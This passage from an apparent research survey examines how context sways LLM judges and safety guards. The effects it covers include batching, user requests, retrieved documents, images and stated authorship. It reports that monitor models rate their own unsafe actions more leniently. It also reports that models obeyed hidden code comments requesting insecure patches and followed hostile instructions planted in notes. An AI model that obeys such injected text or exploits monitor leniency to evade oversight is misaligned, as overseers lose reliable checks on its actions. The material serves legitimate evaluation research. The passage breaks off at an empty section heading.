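The threshold model explains much of this. Suppose harmful and harmless comments have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Then

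$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{1-D_w}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\kappa$ measures how far apart the two groups are, and $D_w$ is the share of the variance within each group that comes from the context. With $\kappa = 0.84$, a judge unaffected by context has an AUROC of 0.80. If $D_w$ is 1%, AUROC falls to 0.799, while a threshold midway between the groups gives a flip rate of about 4%. If $D_w$ is 10%, AUROC falls to 0.788 and the flip rate rises to about 12%. The loss of AUROC is proportional to the variance and the flip rate to its square root, so the flips become substantial long before AUROC shows much.

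Accuracy can hide flips even without these assumptions, just as F1 can when new errors replace old ones. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be a judge's error rates in two partitions and $e_{AB}$ the share of items it gets wrong in both. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}.$$

Suppose a judge gets 30% of items wrong in each partition, and 22% of items wrong in both. Its accuracy is 70% in each partition, but it flips 16% of its decisions between them.

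AUROC also doesn't reflect a shift in all the scores. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose only from 0.827 to 0.835.

The best-known argument for batching comes from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels. With up to 100 tweets in a prompt, six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, and token costs fell by more than 80%. That may reassure a researcher who only needs the overall share of tweets on a topic. But Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order, so their experiment can't show how many labels would have changed in a different order.

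Hida and colleagues did count individual changes, and they also scored the judges with F2, a relative of F1 that penalises missed papers more heavily than false alarms. In one review, batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. Most of the changes for the worse added irrelevant papers, which F2 penalises lightly.

Scores for ranking have the same weakness. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of one model trained to score documents for a search. Their ranking quality differed by at most 0.010 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten. But when the experimenters shuffled the documents and kept those scoring above a fixed threshold, the average overlap between the sets from two shuffles (the number of documents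 in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.66 for one version and 0.84 for another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked documents slightly better than all five, but its overlap was 0.71. If the two sets are equally large, about 17% of the documents in each are missing from the other. Part of this difference is noise unrelated to order, since a small check found that GPT-5.4 changed 3.7% of its grades when it saw the same order again.

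### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of the neighbours' texts from that of the judge's own verdicts on them, which the threshold-priming experiments could not do. They stopped the model just before it wrote the verdict on a target, changed either the neighbours' texts or the verdicts it had already written, and measured the probabilities for the next verdict. They tested 200 targets per task, each once in the middle of the batch and once at the end.

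On harm and grading, replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Both therefore have an effect, and neither is clearly stronger. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, which is less than the sum of the two and often less than either alone. This is probably because replacing only one pairs texts with verdicts from a different batch, and the mismatch itself affects the judge's decisions. In the cases where the two effects conflicted most, the mismatched versions nearly always left the judge less certain.

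The content of the earlier verdicts also matters. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, and shuffling them among the neighbours changed 5% to 19%. Replacing them with the verdicts the model had given when it judged each neighbour alone changed only 2% to 12%. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether harsh earlier verdicts made the next one harsher or more lenient.

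Shuffling the items around a fixed target changed 4.0% of decisions when the target was first in the batch, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots tested. This may be because a judge writes its first verdict before any others exist. Moving the target to the front is not a remedy, though, because having the judge answer it first still changed 6% to 22% of decisions.

### Voting over orders and batches

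A common remedy is to judge the same batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tested this by comparing the majority verdicts from two partitions. With three orders, 71% to 76% of the original flips remained. With nine orders, which take nine times the compute, 52% to 60% remained.

Voting is this weak for two reasons. First, averaging nine independent scores divides the variance from the context by nine, but flips fall only with the square root of that, by a factor of about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it discards how far each score was from the threshold. Second, the neighbours are the same in every order, so no number of votes can remove the effect of which neighbours are in the prompt. According to the fitted model, 4.5% to 8.9% of items would still flip after unlimited voting.

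Voting over batches with different neighbours removes that effect as well, but the majority verdict doesn't converge on the one the judge gives to the item alone. A single random batch disagreed with the judge's verdict on the item alone for 16.0% of items on average, and the majority vote of fifteen random batches still disagreed for 12.6%. Part of the gap is a general shift in strictness, as with Gemma-4-E4B's harm ratings. Adjusting the threshold so that batches and single prompts gave the same number of positive decisions reduced the average disagreement to 10.4%.

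When the batched and single verdicts disagree, the batched one may be correct. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from fifteen batches matched the human label more often than the single verdict did on the items where the two differed. Judging an item alone is also a context, and it may not be the most accurate one. Its advantage is that every item gets the same context, so a student's grade can't depend on which other students' answers are in the same prompt.

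Batches may even be better if accuracy is the only aim. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score legal passages for a search. Averaging 15 separate scores for each passage raised nDCG@10 from 44.9% to 46.8%, while averaging over 15 batches raised it from 43.8% to 51.3% with the best method of batching. Two other models gave broadly similar results, though all three are now old. These findings don't conflict with the results on voting, because Korikov and colleagues measured quality rather than flips, and comparison can help in judging relevance. In batches of 90, the models could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the batch, but batches of 30 largely avoided this problem.

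### Training for consistency, or separate prompts

Developers who can train the judge can make it less sensitive to order. Frohmann and colleagues showed a model the same documents in two orders and penalised it for giving a document two different scores. With two orders, the quantity they minimised comes to

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\big[(s_1 - \tilde{y})^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{4}\operatorname{mean}\big[(s_1 - s_2)^2\big],$$

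where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a document's scores in the two orders, $\tilde{y}$ is the score it should have, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the means are over documents. Without the first term, the model could satisfy the second by giving every document the same score.

This training produced the version with an overlap of 0.84, while ordinary training on a single order produced the one with 0.66. This training also reduced the effect of a change that was not part of it. When the experimenters replaced one of the 100 documents, the top ten among the other 99 changed for 36% of queries, compared with 65% after ordinary training. It did not remove the effect of renaming the documents' labels, which needed a separate penalty.

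Complete separability requires keeping the items apart. Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt wherever the items are ambiguous, or a modified attention mechanism that limits each item and its verdict to drawing on the shared instructions and that item. Separate prompts cost less than they used to, because many providers now store the instructions after the first request and charge a reduced rate for reading them again. For example, if the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, each item is 100 tokens, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, one item per prompt costs as much as 2,100 full-price tokens per item without storage and 300 with it. A batch of 25 costs 180 per item without storage and 108 with it. These figures exclude the output and the small cost of storing the instructions.

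Providers usually cache only instructions above a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so an operator with a short prompt may not get the discount. The operator can still measure the effect of batching without human labels. This involves judging a sample of items individually and in two random partitions into batches, counting the decisions that differ, and comparing that count with the number of decisions that flip when the labels are renamed.

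## Requests, documents and images beside the response

Judging every response in a fresh conversation removes the earlier items and verdicts, but the judge still reads the user's request and, in many systems, retrieved documents or images. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and the model refuses, the judge reads a harmful request and a harmless response, and has to avoid marking the response as harmful because of the request.

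### Harmful requests with harmless responses

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses by having seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, found that 1,535 of the responses (3.7%) complied with a malicious intent. Even if all 1,535 were responses to prompts labelled malicious, at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe.

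A judge that ignored the responses and flagged every pair with a malicious-labelled prompt would flag about 22,200 pairs. At least 20,700 of those flags would be false alarms, which is more than half of all the safe responses in the corpus. A judge only partly influenced by the request would do better, but the extra flags caused by the request would still fall mostly on safe responses, because most responses to such requests are safe.

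The 93% figure depends on what "malicious" means. About 84% of the malicious-labelled prompts come from two datasets of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, and a model can obey one without doing harm. The judge that labelled the responses also saw the requests, so its labels may contain some of the same error. Two people checked 1,050 pairs and agreed with the judge on 95% and 93%, which suggests the error isn't large.

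A smaller dataset from Microsoft avoids both problems. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label the severity of 1,250 prompts and, separately, of the responses from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. If every response to a harmful prompt were flagged, only 12.8% of the flagged responses would be harmful, and 32 of the 141 harmful responses would be missed because their prompts were harmless. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

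The request is still useful evidence. Mishra and colleagues trained five safety classifiers on their corpus and tested them with and without the response. For four of them, 46% to 49% of flags were correct given only the prompt, compared with 58% to 64% given both. For the fifth, Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 7% to 75%. These tests show what each classifier could work out from the prompt. They can't show how often the request changed the verdict, because they never paired the same response with a different request, and measuring a noise floor would not have fixed this.

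### A flag before the agent has acted

A guard model is a judge specialised for safety. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built one called TACIT, which computes its score from a language model's internal states as the model reads the record of an agent's work. They revealed some records one step at a time and scored each partial record. In one, a patient asks the agent to help optimise the settings of a neural implant, using feedback from a health dashboard. TACIT's score is already 0.81, well above its threshold of 0.5, before the agent has done anything.

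The agent later changes the implant's settings without permission, so the benchmark labels the whole record unsafe and the early flag counts as correct. But Jiao and Anderson note that the same kind of evidence appears in records that end in a refusal. A guard could therefore score well on such a benchmark partly by judging requests, but in use it might stop an agent that was about to refuse.

Another guard, AgentDoG, gave the highest possible score to a request for the user's latest note about a budget. Its score fell to zero when the agent searched for the note, then returned to the maximum when the agent obeyed a hostile instruction in the note. These are two chosen examples with no noise floor, so they show that a request alone can trigger a flag, but not how often this happens. The request was relevant in both because it determines what the agent has permission to do.

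### When the instructions make the request count

A prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) tells the judge to consider the whole conversation, because a response that looks harmless alone "may be harmful given the red-team escalation". Under that policy, the same response may deserve different verdicts in different conversations, as with the warning about bleach.

Other instructions limit the judge in the opposite direction. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) quotes a rubric that requires a verdict of "safe" whenever the request is not harmful. A judge that followed this rubric literally would pass all 32 harmful responses to harmless prompts in the Microsoft data.

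Yang and colleagues also found that model judges overrate the harmfulness of responses that agree to a harmful request but contain nothing useful. The judges did this even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless. The request may cause the error, but the wording of the response could too, because "Sure, here is how to make a bomb" sounds alarming even if nothing follows it.

Hiding the request from the judge would remove its influence, but also the information in it. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), which predates today's model judges, classifiers identified safe responses with an F1 of 86.8% when they saw the preceding context and 81.2% when they didn't. The dataset was designed so that context would be relevant.

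### One response after different requests

The direct test is to show a safety judge the same response after a harmful request and after a harmless one, using a response that deserves the same verdict both times. No published study appears to have done this, which is surprising because the test would be easy to run.

The closest design measures helpfulness instead of safety. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took human-rated responses and had reward models and model judges score each one after its own request, after other people's requests and after a generic instruction such as "Please respond." It also used three paraphrases of the original request, and a safety version would need a similar baseline.

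They also measured how strongly scores cluster by request. In one dataset, 26% of the variation in human ratings was between requests and the rest was between responses to the same request. For the 18 released models they tested, between 45% and 65% was between requests. Much of this clustering must come from something that responses to the same request have in common, such as their topic, rather than from the models scoring the request itself. The clustering remained substantial when the generic instruction replaced the request, and for two Claude judges the share of variation between requests moved by less than six percentage points.

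Removing the request made the scores less accurate. Across requests, the correlation between the models' average scores and people's average ratings was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the request and between −0.03 and 0.15 without it. These results are not a juxtaposition effect, because the request is relevant context for helpfulness. But they show why ordinary transcripts are poor evidence about the influence of requests. Harmful requests and the responses to them share topics and vocabulary, so a judge that seems to react to the request may be reacting to the same words in the response.

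In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) instead kept the context fixed and changed the response. They used 493 medical conversations, each paired with one rubric criterion. For each conversation, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs.

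The remaining verdicts probably depended more on the conversation and the criterion than they should have. But Mistral may have caused some of the failures by writing two responses that both met the criterion or both missed it, and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. Both models are also small and old. Bagaria and colleagues report that a classifier trained only on the criteria predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This is weaker evidence, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. They did not measure a noise floor, which matters less here because the verdict should have reversed in every pair.

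### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the user's request before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a guard model reads those documents too. The study used three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and prompted two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, to act as guards as well.

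The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and added five matching Wikipedia passages to each. Eight models answered the longer requests, giving 54,179 responses. The guard models judged each request with and without the passages. They also judged the same response after both the plain request and the request with passages.

Verdicts on requests flipped in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard, averaging 10.9%. Verdicts on responses flipped in 5% to 15% of cases, averaging 8.4%. A guard that was stable on one task was not necessarily stable on the other. For example, GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on requests and the highest on responses.

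She and colleagues ran the guards at temperature zero but did not measure a noise floor. Even trivial edits can change a model's output. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording a safety judge's instructions changed the share of responses it called harmful by up to 10.8 percentage points for the average model tested. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that paraphrasing descriptions of patients changed a model's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender. Some of the flips that She and colleagues counted may reflect this general sensitivity.

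The direction of the flips partly makes up for the missing baseline. If a guard judges the same prompt twice, the second run should correct as many errors as it introduces, because the two runs are interchangeable. With the passages, 72% of flips on harmful requests turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. She and colleagues labelled 150 of the flips on responses by hand, and 64% of those went from correct to wrong. Chance would very rarely produce a split that uneven, so the longer input did make the guards less accurate. The net loss on responses is modest, at roughly 2.4 percentage points, because 8.4% of verdicts flipped and the errors introduced exceeded those corrected by 28% of that (64% minus 36%).

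#### What caused the flips

Adding one passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When the guards judged responses, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. Another search method lowered most of the rates, but many flips remained. The flip rate also depended on which model had written the response, but no pattern held for every guard.

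When random Wikipedia passages replaced the matching ones, the flip rate on responses fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five guards, so most of the flips remained even without relevant passages. On requests, random passages lowered the flip rate for three guards and raised it for two.

The template that adds the passages also includes an instruction to answer using only the model's own knowledge and the documents. This instruction is the same for one passage as for ten, so it could explain why the first passage matters so much more than the rest, but this remains untested. Giving the guards the template with no passages would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction.

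The passages also pushed verdicts on requests towards "safe". She and colleagues tested 1,569 harmless requests, most of which sound harmful, and about 14% of verdicts flipped. This time only a third of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and most removed a false alarm. The most likely explanation is assimilation, in which the neutral tone of an encyclopaedia makes nearby text look harmless. For Llama Guard 4, 24% of verdicts on harmful requests flipped and about 90% of those flips were towards "safe", so the share of harmful requests it missed rose by about 19 percentage points. Verdicts on responses had no clear direction, with 46.5% of flips in a hand-labelled sample of 200 going from safe to unsafe.

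The random passages were irrelevant to the requests by design. The matching passages are also irrelevant to whether a request is harmful, since an article about poisons doesn't make a request for help with a poisoning any safer. They are a less clean test for responses, because the models had those passages in context when they wrote the responses, and a guard could reasonably judge a response less harmful if it only repeats an encyclopaedia.

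#### Attempts to prevent them

She and her colleagues tried two fixes. One was setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on responses. In about 20% of cases, GPT-oss-20B used up its token limit before reaching a verdict, so they left it out of this comparison.

The other fix, an instruction to ignore the passages, lowered the flip rate on responses for all five guards and on requests for three. But for four guards, it increased the share of flips on requests that went from correct to wrong. An operator who has the original request can give the guard that request without the passages, unless the guard also has to check the passages for hostile instructions or the response for accuracy.

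### Unsettling and informing a judge

Irrelevant context can change many verdicts without pulling them towards what the context shows. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What the Image Shows* with 13 models that read both text and images. Each model labelled a phrase in each of 200 sentences on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. For example, "kicked the bucket" is figurative if someone has died and literal if someone has spilled water. Each sentence appeared alone, with a picture of the meaning it used, or with a misleading picture of the opposite meaning.

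The guidelines required labels to be based on the sentence alone, and the main version of the prompt included an instruction to ignore the pictures. Adding the matching picture still changed 20.5% of labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. When the experimenters kept the picture but deleted the instruction, 11.6% of labels changed. They didn't repeat identical prompts, so they had no direct measure of noise, and the 11.6% probably overstates it because deleting a meaningful instruction can itself affect labels. Even so, every model changed more labels when a picture was added than when the instruction was deleted, though the gap was small for GPT-5.2, at 10.0% and 9.1% for the two pictures against 7.7% for the deletion.

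The labels differed between the matching and misleading pictures in 17.1% of cases, but only 37% of those differences were towards the meaning in the misleading picture. Agreement with the human majority hardly changed, at 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with the matching one and 54.7% with the misleading one. Omar and colleagues conclude that the pictures destabilise the judges "without informing them".

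A small calculation separates the two effects. Let $f$ be the share of verdicts that change and $q$ the share of those changes that go towards the character of the context. The net movement is

$$m = fq - f(1-q) = f(2q-1).$$

$m$ is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Context that changes a judge's verdicts in no consistent direction gives a large $f$ and an $m$ near zero. Context that gives a judge useful information also moves its verdicts towards the correct answer, which $m$ alone can't show. In the picture experiment, $f$ is 0.171 and $q$ is 0.37, so $m$ is −0.044. About 17% of labels changed, but the net shift was only about four percentage points away from what the misleading picture showed.

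Omar and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that the presence of an image, and not its content, affects a judge. For 12 of the 13 models, labels did not move towards the misleading picture more often than away from it, and across all the models they moved away in 63% of cases. This looks like a weak contrast effect, which would require the content to matter. Perhaps seeing the wrong meaning makes the right one more obvious. Both pictures also showed a meaning of the phrase, so the claim about presence needs a test with a blank or unrelated picture.

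Guards can also fail to use relevant context. Jiao and Anderson compared 180 pairs of agent records in which only a tool's description differed. In one pair, the agent sends a user's name and password to a login tool. The safe version of the tool calls these fields "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and doesn't explain them, so the agent could easily put the password in the wrong place. Three guards scored the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance.

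The information was nevertheless present inside the guards. A simple measurement of their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used. A similar measurement on Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, then ranked only 54% of pairs "correctly", so it was not just detecting any change to a tool's description. This control provides a noise floor for the internal measurement, but not for the guards' verdicts. A badly described login field may also not be much of a danger. The benchmark specifies the hazard, and nobody reran the actions to see whether they failed.

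### The same edit in different surroundings

Context and target are harder to separate when a judge compares whole documents. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in each of many Wikipedia passages by negating it, swapping "and" with "or" or replacing a name. Seven models scored the similarity of the original and altered passages from 0 to 100. In some trials the sentence kept its own surroundings, while in others both versions appeared among sentences from an unrelated article.

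The same edit received a higher average similarity score when placed in unrelated text in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit type. The largest difference was 9.7 points, for negations scored by Google's Gemma 4. Changing the prompt's definition of similarity changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related text gives the edit something to contradict. A sentence denying that O'Hare is busier than Midway conflicts with an article that describes O'Hare as a major hub, but not with one about the film *Goodfellas*. If so, the surrounding text was relevant and the models may have been right to give different scores. The models were also scoring whole passages, including the surrounding text, so the difference is not a juxtaposition effect. The experimenters report no exact-repeat baseline, but each average covers at least 100 passages, and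 random noise would not favour unrelated text so consistently.

The effect of the edit's position is harder to defend. When the edit was in its original surroundings, GPT-4o's similarity score fell by up to 5.3 points more for an edit in the first half of a passage than for one in the second half, and Gemma 4's fell by up to 6.0 points more. The difference was about one point or less for the other five models. The experimenters always altered the middle sentence of the article and changed only how much text they kept on either side, so the effect can't be defended on the grounds that an article's opening matters most. For GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the score for the same edit therefore depends on where someone cut the passage.

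## Apparent authorship, stakes and labels

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 works as a company's email assistant and sends a confidential document to an outsider. It sometimes rates the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 when the experimenters present the action in a new conversation, but sometimes at 0 when they ask in the conversation where it acted.

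A judge may also see who wrote a response, what will happen to the writer if it scores badly, or what other agents think of it. This information doesn't change whether a piece of code works, although some of it may be evidence of whether it does. Its effect on verdicts ranges from almost nothing to a complete reversal.

### An action in the judge's own turn

A chat model's input marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant (the model itself). Khullar and colleagues used these marks to imply authorship. In their baseline, the action to be rated appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces an action and rates it within one response. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

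In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and each project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The experimenters chose problems that an older model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. In the baseline, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the chance that a randomly chosen failing patch outscored a randomly chosen working one, counting ties as half, rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively.

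Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a patch that already scores 9 has little room to rise. If so, a model that rated all its own patches slightly more leniently would also appear to favour the failing ones. In either case, the ratings become worse at ranking working patches above failing ones.

In a second coding test, on security, the experimenters hid comments in the code that were disguised as instructions from its maintainers and requested something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the patch. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the patch appeared to be the judge's own. That ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and the difference would matter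 to an operator. In the same-turn format, the comments that misled the model are still in its context when it rates the patch, so they may also affect the rating.

The computer-use tests included 200 scripted situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. Some models rated the actions in these situations as less risky when they appeared in an assistant turn, even though the models hadn't produced them. Across the tests, extreme reversals towards leniency were five to ten times as common as those towards strictness. However, the experimenters left out cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. The model may have recognised the danger best in those cases, so leaving them out could exaggerate the leniency.

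Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Fixed actions and changing actions

The cleanest of these comparisons puts the same patch in either the user's turn or an earlier assistant turn, so only its position and the wording of the request differ. Khullar and colleagues also tried three wordings of the baseline and found that the choice made little difference, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the large shifts.

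The same-turn result is harder to interpret. One part of the paper says the model wrote and rated a patch in a single response, while another says the patches came from a model that had not also been asked for a rating. If the model wrote a new patch each time, the baseline ratings were for different code. The fall to 0.92 is therefore better evidence of a juxtaposition effect than the larger fall to 0.89.

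The claim that the bias is strongest for a model's own actions requires a comparison between different actions. Let $r_A$ be the rating of an action in an assistant turn and $r_U$ its rating in a user turn. For one judge, the extra effect of having produced the action is

$$B = (r_A - r_U)_{\text{own}} - (r_A - r_U)_{\text{other}}.$$

Each bracket keeps the action fixed, but the two brackets contain different actions. Suppose a judge rates its own patch 6 in a user turn and 8 in an assistant turn, and rates another model's patch 6 and 6.5 in the same turns. $B$ is then 1.5. A positive $B$ can't be explained by assistant turns raising every rating equally, but it could arise if the judge's own patches were harder to assess than the other model's.

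Khullar and colleagues reduced that problem by having the models rate one another's patches as well as their own. The gaps between formats were largest when a model rated its own patches. If some patches were simply harder to assess, other judges should have shown large gaps on them too. This is good evidence that the models respond to something recognisable in their own work, though it doesn't identify what.

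Another comparison appears to show a larger effect, but it changes the judge as well as the authorship. With fixed patches from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the assistant-turn formats. The plotted comparison has GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. On fixed essays, only three of the ten models had an average shift in favour of essays that appeared to be their own, although the paper describes favourable shifts as more common.

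Developers usually test monitors on fixed examples written by other models or people. A monitor could pass that test and then rate its own actions too leniently in use, so a threshold chosen from the test scores would let more failures through than expected. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context. This takes more compute, because the monitor can't reuse the computation already stored for the agent's conversation.

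Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a similar remedy on 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly higher than the 27.1% for one review with the full history. They beat a second review in the original session, which had an F1 of 21.7%. The result is weak evidence against the remedy, because planted errors are not the model's own mistakes. Song also had to exclude one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Including that run would have made the advantage of fresh reviews over a single review with the full history significant.

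### Naming the author

Khullar and colleagues also showed judges the same insecure patches in a user turn and told each judge that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. A judge's average ratings in the three conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Telling a model that it was the author had a much smaller effect than showing it its own patch in an assistant turn.

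Other experiments have found large effects from a few words about the author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, an unspecified language model or one of the four models.

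When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for almost every pairing of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. On those three topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. The University of Zurich's press release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports a reduction of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on such topics. That figure must describe particular statements, because the average fall was about a third as large.

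The models' explanations suggest that some scores changed because the judge assessed whether the opinion suited its author, although the prompt asked whether the judge agreed with it. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was described as American.

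Labels that only distinguished people from language models had much smaller effects. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed each judge's average agreement by less than one percentage point. Naming the judge as the author lowered agreement for three of the four judges, which is the opposite of self-attribution bias. But the prompt gave the judge's name and country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", and didn't say "you wrote this". A model may be unable to identify itself by name, and the country could have caused part of the drop.

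Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and added invented labels for the author's type, age, gender, ethnicity or education, or for the year of writing. Each pair appeared twice with the labels swapped. The measure was how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had label $a$ and the second had label $b$ than when the labels were reversed:

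$$V = P(\text{first}\mid a,b) - P(\text{first}\mid b,a).$$

All six judges preferred stories labeled 2025 to stories labeled 1950, with $V$ between 9 and 71 percentage points. They also preferred stories labeled "human" to stories labeled "language model", by 7 to 45 points. Education labels had some of the largest effects, up to 74 points for one judge. Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects in no consistent direction.

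The paper calls $V$ a rate of changed verdicts, but $V$ is a net shift, so it gives only the minimum share of choices that flipped. The results for gender and ethnicity therefore show no consistent favouritism, though the labels may still have changed individual choices.

### Why some labels matter more than others

| Experiment | What the judge does | Label | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Rates one insecure patch | The judge, another model or no author | Usually within 5% of the scale |
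| Germani and Spitale | Rates agreement with one opinion | An unspecified language model | Under 1% of the scale |
| Germani and Spitale | Rates agreement with one opinion | A person from China | 6% of the scale for DeepSeek, 24% on political topics |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Chooses the better of two stories | Human against language model | 7 to 45 percentage points |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Chooses the better of two stories | 2025 against 1950 | 9 to 71 percentage points |

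Khullar's weak result for stated authorship is compatible with the Zurich results. Half a point out of ten is 5% of the scale, which is larger than the Zurich effect of calling the author a language model. The large Zurich effects came from the author's nationality, on topics where a judge might associate a country with a particular opinion. Telling a judge that another model wrote a patch gives it no comparable hint about whether the patch is safe.

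Label effects are larger when a judge must choose between two texts, for two reasons. A judge that sees little difference between two stories must still pick one, so a slight leaning can decide the choice. The lack of a "neutral" option may have had the same effect in the face experiments. The labels also push in opposite directions. Suppose "human" adds $\delta$ to a text's score and "language model" subtracts $\delta$. The labels then change the difference between the two scores by $+2\delta$ or $-2\delta$, depending on which text has which label, so swapping them changes it by $4\delta$. Comparing one labelled text with the same text unlabelled would show a shift of only $\delta$.

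Some labels are also relevant to quality. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, while a story's age has little bearing on how good it is. All five judges with clear figures for both kinds of text preferred the newer label more strongly for factual answers than for stories. GPT-4o's preference was 30 points for answers and 16 for stories. These judges may have been using the date partly as evidence, though a judge that can check the explanation itself should need the date less.

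Smaller experiments suggest that even weak labels can affect scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a preliminary estimate that scores were 0.24 points lower when a document's filename named a language model than when it named a human (standard error 0.07), but the experiment used only four texts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more informative design that varies the stated author separately from the true one and compares every score with one the judge gave without a label. That comparison can show whether a "self" label raises scores, an "other" label lowers them, or both.

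The effect of a label may also depend on whether the judge is rating an answer or acting on it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested models on answers described as their own, another assistant's or from nobody in particular. The models rated answers described as their own slightly higher, but the label did not have the same effect on whether they corrected an error. An operator who needs a judge to block or repair something therefore can't assume that a small change in ratings means a matching change in actions.

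### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

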